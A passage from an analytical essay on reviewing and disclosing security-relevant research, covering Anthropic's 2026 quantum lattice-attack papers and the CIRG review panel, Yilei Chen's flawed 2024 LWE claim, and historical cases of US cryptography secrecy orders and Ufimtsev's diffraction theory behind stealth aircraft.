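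His assurance did little to stop the rumours. By 28 November the main one was that somebody had found a fast algorithm for factoring large numbers, which would break RSA, though Anthropic's papers had nothing to do with factoring. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase described the rumour in a blog post, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026).

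Early on Sunday 29 November, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). On the site, the group promised a statement but did not give its subject. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, and Weis had to explain that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he was not announcing anything (The Block, *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks*, 2026).

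The same day, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he knew about the main paper from a briefing, posted a hash of its title. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. Nobody can work backwards from a good hash to the text, but anyone can guess the text, hash the guess and check for a match. Hoskinson could have made guessing hopeless by adding a long string of secret random characters before hashing, but he did not. By 7:10 the next morning somebody had recovered the title, which begins *Quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral lattices and module lattices of small rank*.

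A specialist could learn from the title which ciphers might be at risk, roughly how fast the method was, and that it needed a quantum computer. This was mildly reassuring, since it suggested that RSA was not the target. If the attack had been usable, other codebreakers could have learned where to look from the title alone, so it would be safer to circulate a dangerous draft under a meaningless title.

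Anthropic published at about six that evening, and CIRG released its assessment the same day. The group has 21 members from universities, research institutes and companies, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, who all serve in a personal capacity. CIRG advises on disclosing a break, telling the people it affects and preparing to replace ciphers. Mediasat noted that when the group launched, its website did not explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority. The reviewers advised Anthropic, which kept the decision for itself, and nothing public suggests that they could have stopped the papers.

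### Secret numbers behind slightly wrong equations

ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. For example, if the secrets are s = 2 and t = 3, and only remainders after division by 17 are kept, then 3s + 5t = 4 and 7s + 2t = 3. The owner of the key shifts each answer by 1 and publishes 3s + 5t ≈ 5 and 7s + 2t ≈ 2. Anyone who solves these as if they were exact gets s = 0 and t = 1 instead of the secrets. Trying all the possible errors is easy with two unknowns, but there are far too many combinations with hundreds. The best attacks treat the problem as a search for the lattice point nearest to the published numbers.

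In an unstructured version, all the coefficients (here 3, 5, 7 and 2) are independent random numbers. ML-KEM instead arranges them in square blocks, and the first row of each block determines the rest. Each row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed. A block that starts with (3, 1, 2, 5) continues with (−5, 3, 1, 2) and (−2, −5, 3, 1). The length of a row in a block is the ring degree, n, and the number of blocks along each side of the table is the rank, k. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, has n = 256 and k = 2, so 1,024 numbers determine all 262,144 in the table.

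*Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes of communication with the middle version of ML-KEM, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic curve. FrodoKEM, which lacks the structure that makes ML-KEM compact, needs about 31,000 bytes at the same security level.

However, attackers can also exploit the repeated pattern. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein on the cr.yp.to blog, describes the history of such attacks on lattices of rank 1. Craig Gentry used these lattices in 2009 in a system for computing on encrypted data, and a quantum computer could now break the standard form of that system in polynomial time. ML-KEM's designers knew of earlier advances against rank 1 when they chose higher ranks in 2017. In June, Bernstein asked whether such advances would stay confined to rank 1. Five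 months later, Anthropic's main paper reported an advance against higher ranks, though only for lattices far larger than any cipher uses.

### An attack that is fast only at enormous sizes

The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of LWE with this block structure, in quasi-polynomial time. The exponent in its running time is a power of log n, which grows much more slowly than the n in the exponent of an exponential-time attack.

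An attack that is faster for large enough n can still be irrelevant to a real key, as two invented formulas show. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂n)⁴). At n = 256, the old attack takes about 2^77 steps and the new one takes 2^4096. If n doubles repeatedly from there, the new attack first becomes faster at n = 524,288, where it still takes about 2^(130,000) steps.

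CIRG estimated that even with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, the real algorithm would not come close to breaking ML-KEM-512 or the smallest version of ML-DSA. By comparison, trying every AES-128 key takes about 2¹⁴³ gates. Three researchers who had reviewed the paper told NPR that the attack was completely impractical, because the quantum computer would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

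The method's advantage grows with n, but the designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA fixed n at 256 and raise the security level by increasing the rank, from 2 to 3 or 4 in ML-KEM. Larger keys therefore don't increase that advantage. A consequence check with both standards on its target list would have released the paper, even at the strict threshold that would have held the HAWK attack.

The reviewers also looked further ahead than such a check would. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon but does not know whether improvements could ever reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. Anthropic said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, although it still counts ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms. There is also some progress in attacks that run on ordinary computers. IT-Administrator mentions recent attacks on structured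 lattices that build on OpenAI's October disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and whose running time grows slightly more slowly than an exponential. Anyone who had approved that disproof for release as a pure existence result with no bearing on lattices would have been wrong within weeks.

Anthropic tried to extend its own method into a practical attack on widely used schemes and failed. It found no better attack on any mainstream lattice cipher using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many attempts it made or how much computation they took, so it is hard to know how much weight the failure deserves. In the AES work, Claude at first gave up because it assumed the task was impossible.

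### Three results in the defenders' favour

The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that the four papers show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. A proof that links two problems can give people some reason to trust a cipher, if breaking the cipher would also solve a problem that people have attacked for decades without success. Better estimates help designers choose key sizes.

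CIRG considered the findings meaningful evidence for the security of mainstream unstructured systems, which bears on whether anyone should accept FrodoKEM's extra 29,000 bytes. A relevance classifier, like Mark Chen's reported ban on lattice prompts, would probably have stopped all four papers, which provide the best new evidence on what to use instead if ML-KEM weakens.

Holding back only the attack would also have been unsafe. Readers who saw three encouraging papers and no discouraging one would have thought too highly of lattices in general, and some might have kept using structured lattices as a result.

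### What CIRG asked for

CIRG recommended that organisations continue moving to post-quantum ciphers, because breaking RSA or elliptic curves would take a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs. It advised them to choose the highest security level each application can support, and encouraged them to combine ciphers based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It also wanted systems in which a single cipher is easy to replace.

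CIRG also wants AI developers to share which attacks they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. CIRG member Chris Peikert had made a similar case in an opinion article on 20 November, described in Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. He wanted academic cryptographers to have access to the strongest models, with enough computing time to test them, and companies to publish their failed attacks. Otherwise, he argued, people may abandon sound ciphers because they don't know how the models have fared against them.

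If a company regularly published a list of ciphers that its models had failed to break, omitting a cipher would suggest that they had broken it. OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced this problem in November with the weaknesses they were withholding. Leaving the affected cipher off the list would have given attackers a hint, and no longer publishing the list would also have attracted attention. Reporting at fixed intervals, a few months late, would reduce the problem but would make the reports less useful.

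### The dispute over secrecy

Elliot Glazer, a mathematician, objected that the main paper had not needed this "failed attempt" at responsible disclosure. He thought Anthropic and everyone else who kept the secret for weeks had caused unnecessary panic. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had read a draft, tried to calm people before the release by posting that he did not think the result affected Bitcoin or Ethereum. The next day he asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

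The alarm reached beyond social media. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that experts told CNN the lack of information had caused undue panic in boardrooms. Hours before the release, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several government agencies.

Thezvi replies that the critics were wrong to assume nothing serious was going on just because this result was harmless. Within days, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they were withholding weaknesses in cryptography now in use, unrelated to the lattice papers. This reply justifies the public's fear better than it justifies Anthropic's secrecy, because holding back the lattice papers did not protect anybody from those other weaknesses.

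A better defence of the delay is that on 16 November nobody outside Anthropic had checked how far the method could go, and in the HAWK case a model had needed only about 60 hours to get from a published theorem to a working attack. However, the lattice algorithm needs a quantum computer that does not exist, so nobody could have used it in November, whatever the key size, unless they had also found a version for ordinary computers. Two weeks of review was still justified to rule that out.

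The last three days are harder to defend. By then the secret was leaking, and Anthropic could have announced that its forthcoming papers did not affect any system in use. Aaronson had already written much the same without stopping the rumours, but he was not speaking for the company. People would then have asked whether Anthropic had found anything else. It probably had, since a separate discovery had reportedly prompted the NSA's earlier request to pause. A denial would therefore probably have been false, and declining to answer would have encouraged the rumours about factoring.

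### Chen's claim and the cost of each route

Yilei Chen, a researcher in Shanghai, did the opposite and publicly posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) in April 2024. He claimed to have a quantum algorithm that solved LWE in polynomial time for certain ratios between the modulus (17 in the example above) and the size of the errors. His claim was far more serious than Anthropic's, because the algorithm would have been faster on large enough problems and would have worked without any block structure. The ratios did not include ML-KEM's, so even a correct proof would not have broken the standard, but it would have removed much of the reason to trust it.

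Chen's paper also shows how a reassuring theorem can help an attacker. Oded Regev had proved that anyone who could solve LWE efficiently could use a quantum computer to solve certain hard problems on every lattice. Cryptographers cite this as evidence that LWE is hard. Chen, who believed he had solved LWE, used the same theorem to extend his attack to all lattices. At least some of the encouraging results in Anthropic's papers, which also connect one problem to others, may help an attacker in the same way if anyone solves that problem.

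Experts took eight days to find an error in Chen's proof. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick found it independently on the same day, and Chen added a note saying he did not know how to fix it. TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* describes a panel a few weeks later where leading cryptographers discussed the episode. Adi Shamir said researchers weren't yet sure whether anyone could repair the proof. Gentry felt more optimistic than before, because the error meant there was no working attack. Tal Rabin of Amazon thought the eight days had pushed people to test the proposed standards harder. NIST published the standards in August as planned.

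On 31 July 2026 Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, posted a draft claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for another problem. An efficient solution would have undermined confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. About two weeks later, according to the security company Keyfactor, three researchers proved that his argument could not lead to one. Simon posted a revised version in October.

| | Chen, 2024 | Simon, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
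|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Open preprint | Open draft | Private review, then publication |
| Time to an expert verdict | 8 days | About 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Verdict | Wrong | Argument cannot work | No threat at real key sizes |
| What people feared meanwhile | Failure of lattice ciphers | Failure of lattice ciphers | Mostly a break of RSA |
| Known expert labour | Volunteers, two of whom found the error | Three researchers wrote a counter-proof | Several early reviewers and a panel of 21 |

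Private review was therefore no faster and did not prevent alarm. The openly posted claims also caused alarm, but about the right ciphers, and anyone with the skill could look for the error. A panel chosen in advance may not include the person who would have noticed it. But open posting works only if the claim is harmless or wrong. If Chen had found a fast method for ordinary computers that covered ciphers in use, attackers could have used the eight days of public discussion to write the program.

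Nobody has published how many hours the reviewers spent in any of these cases. If five people spent half their time on Anthropic's four papers for two weeks, the review would have taken five working weeks in total. At the same rate, one specialist would need about a year to review the 39 papers that an imperfect classifier might hold from OpenAI's October release. CIRG could manage one or a few such releases, but not regular releases from several companies.

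### What Lean proofs change for reviewers

Anthropic published proofs of its main claims in Lean 4 along with the papers, as Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* notes, and AI helped write the code. Such proofs are especially useful for quantum algorithms. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, pointed out that findings like Anthropic's are hard to verify because the quantum computers needed to run them don't exist yet, The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports. A sceptic could run the HAWK program and see a forged signature, but nobody can yet check the quantum attack that way.

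The experts spent eight days deciding whether Chen's proof was right. If he had tried to write it in Lean, with faithful definitions, he would have got stuck at the faulty step before anyone else had seen the paper. Formalizing the proof by hand in 2024 would probably have taken much longer than eight days, but an AI model can now do a good part of the work.

Even with a Lean proof, Anthropic's reviewers would still have had to do their main task, which was to work out what the result meant for security. Knodel observes that a formally verified proof does not by itself establish the security implications that people attribute to it. The theorem about running time is true whether the attack on ML-KEM-512 takes 2¹⁰⁰ operations or more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and people had to work out which. They also had to confirm that the problem in the Lean file was the one the standards rely on.

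Checked proofs also remove the accidental protection that doubt about a paper's correctness provided. Someone who wanted to exploit Chen's paper in April 2024 could not be sure it was correct, and might reasonably have waited. With a checked proof, they can start work the day it appears. Posting papers before reviewing them is therefore becoming riskier as provers become more reliable, at least for attacks that an ordinary computer can run.

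## State review of American cryptography and Soviet diffraction theory

The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers in 2026 could advise the company but not overrule it. Between 1977 and 1987, American officials could threaten inventors with prison for describing their own work, and the best-known threats concerned inventions that protected people. Soviet officials appear to have made the opposite error by restricting too little. In 1962 a Moscow publisher openly sold a book about how waves diffract at edges, and American engineers later used it to design aircraft that Soviet-made radar could barely detect.

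### The 1977 letter and two secrecy orders

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, was preparing a symposium that included papers on new encryption schemes. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes a letter from a member named Joseph Meyer, who warned that the talks could expose the speakers and the society to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. His legal argument had some basis. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that export rules cover technical information as well as equipment, and that officials have applied them to open meetings inside the United States because foreigners might attend.

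The IEEE went ahead. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally, and the government took no action. A Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative. Landau reports in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that the inventors of RSA were among the people Meyer was warning. If they had given in, the cipher that later protected much of the world's online commerce might have reached the public more slowly.

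That October, a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist there, had invented to keep intruders out of computers. Six months later the Patent Office forbade Davida to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Officials didn't tell him why, for how long, or how to appeal. According to Landau, the NSA had asked for the order. The university's chancellor protested, newspapers covered the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June 1978. Three engineers in Seattle who wanted to sell a cheap voice scrambler received a similar order, which wasn't lifted until October.

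Davida's device and the scrambler were both defensive, but Wallerstein reports that the government feared open research would give foreign states ciphers the NSA could not easily break, and would alert them to weaknesses in the ones they had. The order on Davida may therefore have been correct by the standard of an agency that reads other countries' messages, and a false positive by the standard of a bank that needed protection. The NSA was still responsible for both reading foreign messages and protecting American ones in 2026, when it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

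### From grant proposals to finished papers

In 1980 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American university research, was sending cryptography proposals to the NSA for review. The NSA concluded that the probable results of two of them, by the RSA inventors Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would seriously harm national security if published. Like Mark Chen's rule at OpenAI, this review filtered questions and had the weakness that reviewers had to guess the answers.

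The NSF funded both Adleman and Rivest. Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classifying and to hold it for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated its own. MIT thought the rule unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The rule depended on the researcher noticing that a result was sensitive.

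A nine-member panel, the Public Cryptography Study Group, then looked for a general arrangement. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group first considered making authors submit every cryptography paper to the NSA, but rejected this, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it proposed a scheme that would be voluntary for both authors and journals. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency would reply promptly with any changes it wanted and as much explanation as it could give. An author who disagreed could appeal to five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

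Davida, a member, wrote the only dissent. He doubted that reviewers could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory. He also thought that businesses with weak encryption were a greater danger to the country than anything academics might publish.

Wallerstein counts about 46 papers handled under the scheme by 1982 and says the NSA objected to two of them. Landau gives 35 for the same year, also with two objections. The totals may date from different months, but on either count the agency objected to roughly one paper in 20. By January 1988 it had received more than 500 papers and would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher didn't publish at all because of an NSA request.

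These figures don't give an error rate. Neither account identifies the two papers, so an outsider can't tell whether they were hazards or false positives, and misses are even harder to count. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and it disliked that journal referees received their copies at the same time as its own staff. LLL, which appeared in the same year as both counts, fits the description of a blockbuster fairly well, but its inventors would have had no reason to send it to the NSA.

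The scheme was also easy to run at the time. Wallerstein notes that a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA understood the subject because it used it daily. At the 2025 rate of about 2,300 papers a year, objections to the same share of papers as in Wallerstein's count would number about 100 a year, leaving a five-person appeal committee little time for other work.

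### A secrecy order on a way to prove identity

In 1986 Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, devised a way for people to prove who they are without revealing a password or card number. A dishonest shopkeeper who copies a card number can use it later, but under their scheme he could watch any number of purchases and still be unable to pose as the customer.

A stripped-down version with tiny numbers works as follows. Everyone uses the public number 77, a product of two primes that nobody is supposed to know. The customer's card holds the secret number 10. A public register lists its square, 100, as the remainder after division by 77, which is 23. To identify itself, the card picks a random number, say 6, and sends the square, 36. The shop's terminal then chooses one of two requests at random:

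- If it asks for the random number, the card sends 6, and the terminal checks that 6² is 36.
- If it asks for the random number times the secret, the card sends 60. The terminal checks that 60² and 36 × 23 leave the same remainder, which is 58.

A forger can prepare a card to answer either request but not both, because anyone who knew both answers could divide 60 by 6 and get the secret. Each round therefore catches a forged card half the time, and the card has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds. The terminal receives only one of the two answers in each round, which reveals nothing about the secret. A thief who started from the register would have to find a square root of 23 modulo 77, and for large numbers that is as hard as factoring.

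In *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, Feige, Fiat and Shamir estimated that their full scheme was about 100 times as fast as RSA-based identification, making it practical for a smart card. A blocklist covering factoring would probably have stopped the paper, since the scheme is secure only if factoring is hard. A consequence check would have released it because the paper makes no attack easier.

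Shamir and two colleagues applied for an American patent on 9 July 1986. Their application contained the words "potential military applications", so the Patent Office had to send it to all the defence agencies. The Army requested a secrecy order, which the Patent Office had no power to refuse. The Patent Office issued the order on 6 January 1987, three days before its deadline. Shamir and his colleagues had to warn every American they had told about the work and give the Patent Office the name of every foreigner they had told. By then they had lectured on it in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at the International Congress of Mathematicians. They had also submitted a paper to a conference in New York, and Shamir had to tell the organisers that they were legally obliged to destroy their copies.

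American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter telephoned the NSA. Within two days the Patent Office had withdrawn the order, although Shamir waited another month and a half for official notice. The stated reason for the withdrawal was that the inventors were not American citizens. The NSA wouldn't comment, but Shamir was convinced that it had helped, and he thanked it when he gave his talk in May.

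The application reached the Army's reviewers because of a stock phrase, and their mistake had little to do with mathematics. Defence Department spokesmen said the reviewers would not have asked for secrecy if they had known that the inventors were foreign or that the work was already public. The NSA's cryptologists knew both facts, but nobody consulted them before the order went out.

Landau nevertheless argues against leaving all such decisions to the NSA. On another occasion the NSA might want secrecy and a different agency might object, so she prefers several reviewers with different interests. Her figures also suggest that inventors rarely challenge secrecy orders. The Patent Office had recently been issuing about 350 new orders a year and receiving about 50 petitions for relief. Some of the other inventors may have accepted that secrecy was justified, but few could have counted on help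 from friends at Bell Labs and a reporter who had prepared a front-page story.

### How Ufimtsev calculated a radar echo

Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist who worked on the theory of how metal objects scatter radio waves, published *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* in 1962. Diffraction is the way waves spread when they meet an edge.

A radar transmits radio waves and detects the echo. Engineers express how strongly an object reflects waves back as an area, called its radar cross section. Aronstein (1996), in *The Development and Application of Aircraft Radar Cross Section Prediction Methodology*, explains that the distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft depends on the fourth root of this area. Halving the distance therefore requires cutting the cross section to a sixteenth. The American stealth programme set out in 1974 to cut the distance to a tenth, which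 required reducing the cross section by a factor of 10,000.

To reach that goal, designers had to predict the echo from a shape before they built it. An incoming radar wave drives electric currents through the metal skin, and these currents radiate the echo. Exact solutions exist only for a few simple shapes such as spheres. An older approximation, physical optics, treats each point on the skin as part of an endless flat sheet with the same tilt, then adds up the waves from all the points. This is accurate in the middle of a large panel but inaccurate near its edge, where the current can't continue as it would in an endless sheet.

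The error matters most after a designer has removed the obvious reflections. At a radar wavelength of three centimetres, physical optics gives a square metal plate one metre across a cross section of about 14,000 square metres when it faces the radar squarely, and less than one square metre when one side is tilted back by 30 degrees. The remaining echo comes almost entirely from the edges, where the approximation is unreliable.

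Ufimtsev started from an exact solution Arnold Sommerfeld found in the 1890s for an endless metal wedge. He calculated the physical-optics solution for the same wedge and subtracted it from Sommerfeld's. The difference is the part of the echo from an edge that physical optics leaves out. To estimate the echo from a complicated object, an engineer calculates the physical-optics echo from its surfaces and adds Ufimtsev's correction for each edge.

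The theory also gave designers a rule of thumb favouring straight edges. An edge sends its strongest echo back towards the radar when it lies at right angles to the beam. A curved edge has some point at right angles to the beam from almost any direction, whereas a straight edge produces a strong echo in only a few directions, which a designer can point away from the likely radars. Few designers seem to have known this in the early 1970s. Aronstein describes McDonnell Douglas's 1972–73 study for a radar-evading attack aircraft, carried out at least a decade after Ufimtsev's book. The designers recommended avoiding straight edges altogether, and their smoothly curved outline would have produced a strong echo from nearly every angle.

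### What Lockheed owed to the book

The US Air Force translated the book in September 1971 as part of a programme for following Soviet technical literature, and made it available to military aircraft companies. *History of Stealth Aircraft* (Greenspun, 2016) reprints the best-known account of what happened next, from the memoir of Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret design office, the Skunk Works. Rich recalls that Denys Overholser, a mathematician and radar specialist on his staff, brought him the "Rosetta Stone breakthrough" for stealth. Overholser told him that Ufimtsev had shown how to calculate the radar echoes from a wing's surface and edge and combine them into an accurate total.

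Overholser turned this into a computer program called Echo 1. Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* (2026), a tribute published after his death in April, credits the program with shaping the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says the program could calculate in only two dimensions, so the designers built the aircraft from flat panels. The F-117 entered service in 1983, 21 years after the book came out.

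Lockheed's use of Ufimtsev's method is well documented, but whether the aircraft depended on it is less certain. In the United States, Joseph Keller had developed another theory of diffraction during the 1950s, starting from the same wedge solution. Keller's version broke down in some important directions, such as when a radar pointed straight into a round engine inlet, and Ufimtsev's did not. Kenneth Mitzner, who worked on stealth at Northrop and was an enthusiastic admirer of Ufimtsev, writes in the foreword to *Fundamentals of the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (Ufimtsev, 2014) that the approach then favoured in universities was not developed enough for stealth design.

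Mitzner's evidence also weakens the account of stealth as a single discovery at Lockheed. Northrop's reports had cited Ufimtsev since the late 1960s, before the Air Force translation, and Mitzner published an important extension of the theory in 1974. Northrop then narrowly lost the competition to build the first stealth demonstrator. In *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, Westwick (2021) considers Ufimtsev's contribution major and says that Northrop in particular recognised it as a breakthrough. But he gives equal credit to two decades of American research on radar scattering, to faster computers and to automatic controls that could keep such an awkward shape in the air. Without Ufimtsev's book, Lockheed and Northrop would probably have taken longer, but it is hard to argue that they would have failed.

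### Did Soviet officials see no military value in it?

There is only weak evidence for the popular story that Soviet censors allowed the book because they thought it had no military use. The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* quotes Ufimtsev as saying that senior Soviet designers "were absolutely uninterested" in his theories, but he was speaking decades later, after he had moved to California, and about designers rather than censors. The article also misdates the book to 1966, an error that goes back to Rich's memoir, so it isn't a careful record.

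None of the accounts quotes a Soviet review of the manuscript, so the best evidence about the officials is that they let the book appear. They may have had several reasons. Ufimtsev worked at the Defence Ministry's main radar institute, according to Westwick, so somebody there surely knew that the subject mattered to the military. But an official at a radar institute would naturally think of using the theory to find aircraft. The theory also helps engineers design antennas and predict how radio waves travel through a city. The American work on scattering that Ufimtsev followed was equally open, so a reviewer could reasonably have concluded that the field wasn't secret on either side.

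In hindsight, Soviet reviewers missed the danger in Ufimtsev's book, but even a reviewer in Moscow who thought about hiding aircraft would have struggled to see it in 1962. Lockheed's A-12 spy plane, shaped partly to weaken its radar echo, first flew that year, but the project was secret and its designers had relied on models and trial and error. Computers powerful enough to apply Ufimtsev's corrections to a whole aircraft were still years away. Soviet designers could have used the theory first, but by Ufimtsev's account they weren't interested.

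### Who should review a result

A filter for codebreaking would not have stopped Ufimtsev's book, which has no connection with ciphers. A blocklist or a relevance classifier would have passed it, and a consequence check against RSA or AES would have correctly cleared it. To catch it, the developer would have needed Soviet air defences on the target list and a solver that could design an aircraft. The 2026 review panel would have been no better able to catch it, because its members' expertise is in ciphers.

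A specialist in diffraction could have confirmed that the theory was right and explained what it calculates, but people working on a different problem found the use for it. Overholser worked for a company that wanted to get aircraft past radar, so he could recognise that it needed a method for predicting an echo. Castryck and Decru likewise had SIDH in mind before they found Kani's theorem. A reviewer therefore needs to know who would want the new ability, and that knowledge often lies outside the field where the result was proved. For stealth, much of it was also a military secret in another country.

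One remedy is to ask specialists from many fields, but this soon produces too many false alarms. If any one of 20 reviewers could hold a result, and each independently objected to 5 per cent of harmless results, together they would hold 64 per cent of the harmless ones. It would take less work to ask the author or prover for a short, plain statement of what the result lets someone calculate or build that they couldn't before. For Ufimtsev's book, the statement might read "the radar echo of a metal object with sharp edges, from its shape alone". An aircraft designer could see why that matters without being able to follow the proof, and only results that worried such a reader would need a full review.

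The American cases suggest some simpler checks. Before holding a result, a reviewer should find out whether it is already public, where its authors live and whether it protects anyone. Asking the first two questions would have prevented the Army's error in 1987. Someone whose interests differ from the reviewer's should be able to overrule the decision, much as the Study Group's appeal committee could have advised against the NSA's decisions. A deadline like the NSF's 60 days would also limit the harm from a mistaken hold, even when the author has no influential friends.
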